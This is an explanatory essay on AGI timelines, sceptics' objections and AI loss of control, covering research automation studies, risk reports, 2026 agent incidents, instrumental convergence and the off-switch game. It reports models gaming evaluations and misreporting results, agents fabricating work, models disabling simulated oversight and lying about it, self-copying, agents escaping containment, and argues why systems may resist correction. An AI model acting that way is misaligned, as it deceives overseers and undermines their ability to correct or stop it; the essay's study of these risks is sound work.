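AI has now clearly passed that test. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and much of the theory of prime numbers depends on the location of those zeros. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann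 Hypothesis*). The Lean community has since verified it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The evening before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker result about where the zeros lie.

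It was one of several results from the same ten days. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists others, including two nearly simultaneous proofs separating major classes of algebraic complexity and solutions to a series of smaller conjectures, some of them found by a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop.

Marcus had dismissed a forecast of such results as fantasy, but he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he still objects to the idea that AI did it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the models for months, and Marcus thinks they could not have succeeded without him. He adds that the 250,000-page proof has so far taught mathematicians nothing general about how to do mathematics, and that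 AGI would not have needed a human guide.

He is right that this is not AGI. But "AI cannot do it without an expert" is a much weaker objection than "AI cannot do it", and it may not last, since the schoolgirl's results suggest that lesser problems already require less expertise. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do some dramatic thing, then say that of course it could, and name another. Changing the test can be legitimate, because a machine's success may show that the old test measured less than people thought. A sceptic who changes it should say what the old test got wrong, and Marcus partly does. After OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step towards AGI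 or might be exploiting the fact that Lean can check proofs, with "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure for outsiders to tell which.

### Models do not keep learning after training

Developers normally stop updating a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. The model can use the information it is given during a task, but it retains none of it afterward, so it can keep repeating a mistake that a new employee would probably learn to avoid within a week. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that LLMs are a dead end because they do not learn from experience. A month later, Karpathy gave the same limitation as one of his reasons for thinking AGI is a decade away.

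The gap has since narrowed. The research group Epoch AI has models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times and checks whether they improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially, and that they improve almost as much as people. If their parameters stay fixed during the test, the improvement must come from something they carry forward and reread, such as notes on earlier games. Sutton might not call that learning, but the distinction matters to an employer only if the notes stop working.

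Developers also replace their models so often that a good deal of learning happens between versions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch designed for models that had not seen a certain research paper. By the time Epoch had written up the results, newer models had come out that had evidently memorised the paper's details.

Retraining won't teach a model things that nobody writes down or that a company keeps private, such as which supplier always delivers late, and much of being good at a job is knowing such things. Ten plays of a board game are also a much smaller test than six months in an office. The sceptics' objection now depends on whether notes and long memories will scale up to months of work, and the trend suggests they will.

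### Models do not understand the physical world

LeCun's alternative to LLMs addresses a different weakness, their difficulty with the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that nobody has built a robot that can do tasks without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere without help, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he attributes this to the fact that LLMs work by predicting the next word. This suits code and mathematics, which consist of fairly predictable sequences, but most physical events are much harder to predict than language. A glass that falls off a table may break in countless ways, and a useful system needs to predict that it will break without predicting where every splinter will land.

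He therefore wants to build "world models", which learn the regularities of the physical world and predict the results of actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he said he had left Meta to build them at his new company, AMI, and that he regards LLMs as a dead end.

His account of why LLMs do well at mathematics is hard to accept as it stands. If the next line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be predicted from the lines before it, mathematicians would have written the proof long ago. But mathematics and code both have a small set of symbols and a reliable way of checking the result, and the physical world has neither.

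Language models have some useful knowledge of the physical world, though. In 2022, researchers at Google built SayCan, a system in which a language model chose the steps for a robot doing kitchen errands, such as finding a sponge and bringing it to a spill. But the robot had learned its movements separately, and the system needed another check on which steps were possible from where the robot stood. This fits LeCun's argument fairly well, since the system had learned from text what people do about a spill but not how to pick up a sponge.

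How much this objection should push back forecasts of AGI depends almost entirely on how AGI is defined. It is the best reason to expect high-level machine intelligence late, because that definition includes physical work. It gives little reason to expect a delay in LEAP's AGI, which excludes physical work, or in the automation of AI research, which is done on computers. LeCun would reply that all planning, even in an office, requires a model of the world. AI systems can now complete long pieces of software, which is evidence against that view.

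### Small errors add up over long tasks

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and that any single mistake ruins the whole. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

and for 500 steps it falls below 1%. LeCun and others have used this arithmetic to argue that systems which produce one word or action after another must drift off course on anything long. If a month of skilled work involves thousands of steps, an agent would need almost perfect reliability to do it.

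The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that no mistake can be put right is usually false. Suppose now that the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten. The chance of an uncorrected mistake falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

With the same change, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps, up from about 69. A modest improvement in catching mistakes therefore greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can complete, which probably helps explain why agents moved so quickly from short coding exercises to jobs lasting hours.

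The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, at 17.4 million lines. A model with a 99.9999% chance of writing each line correctly would have about one chance in 36 million of getting them all right in a single pass. The proof exists because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

Agents also recover from mistakes in less tidy settings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about errors had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments over several days and dealt with every technical fault but one, a bug in the software they ran on. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one of the agents found the cause and fixed it.

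Games are also a useful test because a player's earlier choices affect the rest of the game. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, a lost fight ends the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. If a run took 500 decisions and every mistake were fatal, a 90% win rate would require the models to be right 99.98% of the time. They probably make many mistakes and still win.

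The objection has failed as a general law about language models. It is harder to say exactly how long a task they can now complete. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it warned that the measurement depended heavily on the method. Models can correct an error only when something reveals it. A faulty program crashes and Lean rejects a bad proof, but no such signal appears when a researcher starts with a dull question. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents fixed their software faults but still produced bad papers, because they chose their methods too early and never changed them.

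### Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which a computer can easily calculate in mathematics and programming. A research plan or a school's new timetable is harder to score, because the results may take years to appear and experts disagree about them even then. If AI's rapid gains depend on easy scoring, they won't automatically spread to most work.

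AI research is the task that matters most for the date of AGI, because the forecasts with the earliest dates assume that AI will soon do it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more doubtful of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. One company scientist thought a model that was really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research. Models became really good at coding over the following year, and several groups then tested their ability to do research.

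Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently invented and in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. In the test that Owen and Bye describe, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and instructions to find a new method that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

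On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though the model reported that it had. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest, and their own records show that this was deliberate. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own reruns.

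The newer models that knew about SDPO did better but still fell short of the original paper's results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, though its write-up did not mention SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore struggled both to come up with the idea and to make it work once they knew it.

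Epoch's comparison is harsher on the models than it sounds, because Epoch chose a method that people had already found to work and didn't count the human researchers who spent 3,000 hours of computing on ideas that failed. A competent human team starting from the same place might well have scored close to zero too. Epoch would have to give people the same task to know how far behind the models are.

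Kirgis and colleagues came closer to a comparison with ordinary good research. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but had not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model which works on tables of data has met data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results. (Kirgis and colleagues avoided the usual anonymous peer review because it is so erratic. When the same conference had two committees judge the same papers, the outcome implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second attempt.)

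The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the reviews of earlier work and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents then tested their most ambitious ideas on small sets of made-up or hand-picked examples, which could hardly have settled anything, and dropped them within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had concluded there was nothing to find after trying a few signals without success.

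Feedback did not help the agents. An AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent and with papers too long for the conference to consider.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when one of the experiments was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that some outside experts think tighter controls on the agent would have prevented some of the problems. It also quotes Kapoor as saying that the full automation of open-ended research is still a long way off.

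Other tests gave similar results overall, but differed on the models' honesty. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found nothing significant, and their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Whatever explains the difference, a person still has to check everything, which uses up much of the time the agents save.

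Models do somewhat better on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models eleven tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure a trend, but it gives some reason to think that models are improving at open-ended work.

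### Whether open-ended work can become checkable

The objection would be much weaker if developers could build a reliable automatic judge of open-ended work, since they could then train models against it as they train them against Lean. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that their AI reviewers were better at spotting the papers' faults than the agents were at avoiding them, which is when such training works. They also admit that reviewers that reject two bad papers may reject everything.

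Direct evidence suggests that AI models are unreliable judges of research ideas, but that training may improve them. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from October 2026, found that small changes to the set-up could produce very different verdicts on the same question. In Evans's study, the standard AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. But when the researchers trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, it beat the best general models by up to 27% and nearly matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. Models may therefore be able to learn scientific taste from enough examples. However, agreeing with what scientists like is a lower standard than recognising what will turn out to be true, and the scientists in the study tended to favour ideas that resembled their own.

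A different reply is that AI research needs less open-ended judgement than the sceptics suppose. Much of it consists of improving a number that a computer can check, such as a benchmark score or the speed of training. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and that this "unfortunately" includes making better AI. Karpathy, whose doubts in 2025 were about what agents lacked, published a system in 2026 in which an agent repeatedly revises a small model's training code and tests each change. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models compete at a similar task without internet access. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, but combining ingredients close to ones already in the literature was enough to win.

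The companies' own experience supports this reply up to a point. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions, and Anthropic has said that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, according to The Decoder. Those few decisions may be the ones that matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its agents' performance in the company's own research as uneven. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with the help of either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times from a newer model alone, on a task with a clear score.

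AI can therefore speed up its own development a great deal without being able to run a research project. There is a limit, though, for as long as people have to do part of the work. If AI did 80% of it instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual pace, research would go five times faster and no more. Cunningham and colleagues set out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating by itself, with no extra people or computing power. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI methods, *Ȧ* the rate at which it improves, and *C* the capability of the resulting models, and let each ε be the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript rises when the second rises by 1%. The condition is

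$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1.$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The product measures the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better methods produce more capable models and those models find better methods. It is smaller if models can help with only some parts of research, which is why doubts about their judgement matter here.

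Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary several-fold, so the true figure could already be above 15% or well below it.

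Even a loop strong enough to sustain itself might not lead straight to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving the measures used in AI research, from the broad ones that most jobs require. In their models, narrow capabilities can advance quickly while broad ones lag. The mathematical results of 2026 and the research papers rejected that year look rather like the start of such a split. Whether it lasts depends on how much of the judgement that agents now lack can be taught by training them against a score, and the experiments so far are too few and too small to settle that.

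## What researchers reject in the Skynet story

Most people's picture of losing control of AI comes from the *Terminator* films. The Skynet story combines six claims: the machine becomes conscious, it comes to hate people, it acts suddenly, it is a single system, it fights with robots and weapons, and all this will happen soon. The technical case for worry depends on none of them, but researchers reject some more confidently than others. Hardly anyone who works on the problem thinks it depends on consciousness, hatred or robots, while the claims that a takeover would be sudden and that it would come soon both have serious defenders.

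### Consciousness and hatred

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, argues in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk from AI. A driverless car does the same damage to a pedestrian whether or not it has experiences. The institute adds that a machine can have goals without feelings. The simplest explanation of a heat-seeking missile's flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and its lack of any sense of purpose makes it no less dangerous.

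Stuart Russell has argued for years that the danger of AI lies in what a machine can do, whether or not it is conscious. He has also remarked that nobody in mainstream AI is even trying to build a conscious machine, which a Royal Australian Air Force article on AI myths misreads as a reason not to worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines each dangerous capability purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. It defines deception, for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which researchers can test for without settling any question about the machine's inner life.

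The AI researcher Murray Shanahan told Gizmodo that intelligence and consciousness are separate concepts. Shannon Vallor would disagree, but her view, discussed earlier, does little to settle whether people could lose control of AI.

An AI also doesn't need to hate people to harm them. People who build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against the ants whose nest they flood, and the Future of Life Institute worries that people could end up in the ants' position. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, discussed that summer's security incidents in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. He said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, but did not suggest that they bore anyone ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate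 humanity?" the wrong question, because a badly specified objective or a careless deployment can do great harm without malice.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also reject the idea of a machine that hates people, and in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American*, they argue that an AI would have no wish to take over at all. In a 2019 essay for the *New York Times*, Melanie Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be intelligent enough to outwit everybody yet lack the common sense to understand what people want. Both arguments apply to Russell's version of the worry as much as to the film's, so researchers who all reject Skynet still disagree about whether Russell is right.

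### A sudden attack by a single machine

In the first film Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2017 essay that nothing like this would happen, because people would meet and deal with many cruder machines long before anyone built one that was both superintelligent and hostile. LeCun made a similar argument in Seoul. *AI 2027*, among others, suggests the change could come much faster.

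Loss of control would still be a concern even if Brooks and LeCun were right about the pace of AI progress. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could gradually drift away from what people want. A slow loss of control gives people longer to notice and respond, but there is no obvious moment at which to object.

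The worry also doesn't depend on a single master computer. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as something that "one or more" systems can bring about, and the incidents of 2026 involved several agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that OpenAI's agents communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control even if no machine gains it. If AI disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would lose control over whether they ate, even if no system had taken charge.

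### Robots, weapons and an early date

An internet connection would be enough, according to the Future of Life Institute, since a very capable system could make money on financial markets and pay or persuade people to do its physical work. The institute sympathises with Brooks and other robotics pioneers who feel that the tabloids have demonised them. Of the seven capabilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as relevant to loss of control, none requires a body:

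- acting autonomously and carrying out plans;
- deception;
- working out what people believe and intend;
- situational awareness, which includes knowing when a test is under way;
- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- making and maintaining copies of itself.

Robots still matter somewhat, because an AI system without them would depend on people to run power stations and repair computers. That dependence makes human extinction harder to explain than a lasting loss of control.

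The claim about timing has changed most. The Future of Life Institute calls it a myth that people worried about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away, and says most of them expect it to take decades. It cites a poll at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the median answer for human-level AI was 2045. That description no longer fits, because most of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 expected AGI within about ten years, and Dario Amodei has warned of danger within one year. Many researchers still worry without expecting AGI soon, but journalists can now accurately report that some experts think the danger is close.

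### The definition researchers use instead

Researchers do take one part of the film seriously, in which people put a computer in charge of something critical and then find they can't switch it off. That is close to the fuller definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

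In this definition, "general-purpose" excludes thermostats and chess programs, "anyone's" excludes a system that criminals have stolen and can still direct, and the condition about cost excludes a fault that an engineer can fix in an afternoon. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording is broader because it also covers cases where people know how to regain control, say by shutting down most of the world's data centres, but can barely afford to do it.

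Other definitions use different thresholds. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, whereas Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The European Union's code of practice doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition, people will raise false alarms over minor failures and make the real threat look like speculation.

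Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present together for people to lose control of an AI system. The system would need capabilities that let it undermine human control. It would need a propensity to use them that way, either because it is misaligned or because somebody instructed it to. And people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has little opportunity to copy itself, while an agent with access to cloud computing has a good deal. Skynet controlled strategic defence, which gave it almost every opportunity to undermine human control.

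Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed "early signs" of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied files to a new server after being told they were its own code and weights. But agents lost track of longer tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. No one had seen a system combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world. The experts involved disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and called its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous".

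### What has changed since that verdict

Some of the evidence behind that verdict aged quickly, above all the finding that agents lose their way on long tasks.

The closest thing to an update came from a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's findings on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These are essentially the three factors from the earlier report. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and warned that stopping these agents did not show that people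 could stop more capable ones.

The panel also uses a looser definition, in which loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not mention the cost of recovery. An agent that escaped its restrictions for a weekend could meet this definition, but it could meet Bengio and colleagues' definition only if stopping it was extremely costly. Bengio's own language has grown stronger. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. A week later he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

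"Preview" seems the better description. The companies stopped the agents, so the incidents don't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But they do undermine the report's assessment that such behaviour was mostly confined to laboratories.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They are right that talk of uncontrollable agents can distract from who should be liable. But a company can be to blame for poor security while its agents' behaviour also needs explaining. The panel itself found that the OpenAI and Hugging Face case involved neglected cybersecurity basics, and unsafe deployment is one of the three factors.

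In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) published a more sceptical assessment, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. It examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study was good enough to establish that a system had any of the properties, mostly because the experiments were too artificial.

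Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", but Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two assessments differ partly because Uuk and colleagues also wanted evidence that a model knows about itself, and the available tests can't distinguish such knowledge from memorised text.

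Their review covers only systems released by mid-2025, so it does not include the incidents of 2026. They also point out that a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape and spread would require researchers to let it try, which no responsible laboratory would do. Even with better experiments, strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities may therefore come mainly from accidents.

### How loss of control differs from misuse and accidents

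Whether people can regain control matters more than how dramatic the event is. Stix and colleagues classify scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and ends in human extinction. The scheme omits disempowerment, in which people could survive in comfort but have no say in their future. Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include, but Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as a separate outcome from extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

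The verdict of Bengio and colleagues and the review by Uuk and colleagues both concern only active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. They leave out passive loss of control, in which people give up control that no system has tried to take. The two kinds need different remedies, because monitoring an agent for signs of deception doesn't stop an official from approving every recommendation without reading it.

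Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat misuse, misalignment and the way AI fits into society as separate causes of risk, but admit that many real cases combine them. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes an example from a paper prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which somebody deliberately gives an AI the goal of self-preservation. This starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once nobody can stop the system.

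In an ordinary accident, unlike a loss of control, the people responsible can still stop the system and repair it. A fault that is an accident in one setting can be the start of a loss of control in another.

### Four hard cases

A computer worm can escape its maker's control without any intelligence. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to spread slowly and harmlessly. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet. Morris tried to send instructions for killing it, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

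The 1988 Morris worm was outside anyone's control and expensive to clean up, but it doesn't count as loss of control of AI because it was not a general-purpose system. It could use only the few methods Morris had given it, so administrators could study them once and block them permanently. A worm that used a language model to find new weaknesses whenever somebody fixed the old ones would come much closer to the definition, and would meet it if removing the worm became extremely costly. The Morris worm does show that self-copying takes very little intelligence, so the harder part for an AI is to keep evading the people trying to remove it.

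The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 looks at first like a better candidate. An automated program began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share prices plunged within minutes, though nobody had intended it. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour.

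This does not count either, because the programs were narrow and regaining control took five seconds. It is probably a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. But the crash is a counterexample to the idea that a dangerous system must be a single machine with a plan, since each program did roughly what its owner wanted and the harm came from the combination. The same mechanism could have done far more damage if the exchange had lacked a safeguard, or if the programs had been able to move their trading elsewhere when the exchange paused.

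An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target is the case most like the film, but it is an ordinary accident. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and destroys it, the deaths are irreversible, but the commander still has control because he can ground the drone. If the commander had sent it to kill civilians, that would be misuse, which is how Grey and Segerie classify autonomous weapons in general. If the drone kept attacking and ignored orders to return, people would have lost control of it in the everyday sense, but only until it ran out of fuel. Meeting the definition of loss of control would take something like a general-purpose system that directed many weapons and that nobody could shut down without enormous losses.

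Dependence on AI is the hardest case. A government might use AI to assess taxes, pay pensions and draft regulations, having long ago dismissed the people who used to do this work. Switching the systems off would then leave millions of people without an income. But a modern government can't run without electricity either, and people don't conclude from this that it has lost control of the power grid.

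Control depends on whether officials can still change what the systems do. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A government is dependent but still in control if a minister can order a different pension rule, check that the systems have applied it, and move the work to another supplier within a few years. But if officials approve decisions they can't understand, and no one else could do the work, the government has suffered a passive loss of control, even though every system is doing what it was built to do.

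There is no sharp line between these two situations because, as Chin and colleagues explain, control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A minister might still set the overall tax rate while nobody in the department could tell whether a particular assessment was right. Taxpayers might have lost any real chance of appeal years before the minister noticed a problem.

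## Why a system without malice might resist correction

An AI system could resist being switched off without hating anyone or valuing its own life. The usual argument for this runs as follows:

1. People specify goals imperfectly, so what a system pursues will differ somewhat from what they want.
2. A capable system pursues the goal it has, whatever its developers meant.
3. It can achieve most goals better if it stays switched on and its goal stays the same.
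4. So a capable system has a reason to avoid correction.

In this argument, staying on is an instrumental goal, one a system pursues because it helps with other goals. Acquiring resources is another common example. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. Its best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that most AI experts had at most heard of the term.

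None of the argument's premises depends on when a capable system is built, so a researcher can accept all of them and still expect no AGI for decades. Joe Carlsmith's longer version, which the philosopher Thorstad reproduces in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), does concern the period up to 2070, but the reasoning that leads from having goals to seeking power doesn't rely on that date.

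There is plenty of evidence that people specify goals imperfectly, and Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, lists several cases. Developers rewarded one agent for having few dry tomatoes in sight, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a sensible reward can produce the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

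A capable system may not need goals at all, since plenty of software does its job without them. Tarsney (2025) leaves that question open in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but expects people to build goal-directed agents anyway, because such agents could do so much valuable work. Companies have since made considerable progress towards building them.

The dispute is mostly about whether most goals give a system a reason to stay switched on. Even if they do, other reasons can outweigh its reason to avoid correction.

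### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what *U* is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

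Without the person's help, the machine can get the average value of the action, E[*U*], by acting, or 0 by switching itself off. A perfectly rational person allows the action only when it does some good, so waiting yields the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],0).$$

This holds because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of *U* or less than 0.

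Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4,$$

while deferring to the person yields

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

The machine does twice as well by deferring, because the person will stop it in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

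$$0.8 \times 10(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20e = 8 - 12e.$$

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. With a more careless supervisor, the machine would serve the person better by ignoring the switch.

A machine that is certain that *U* is +10 gains nothing by deferring. Acting yields 10, while deferring yields 10(1 − *e*), which is lower unless the supervisor never errs. Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If the machine gives +10 a probability of 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. Few human supervisors are that reliable, especially when judging something complicated.

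Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general rule for a machine whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(*U*) be the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*, and let *C* be the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

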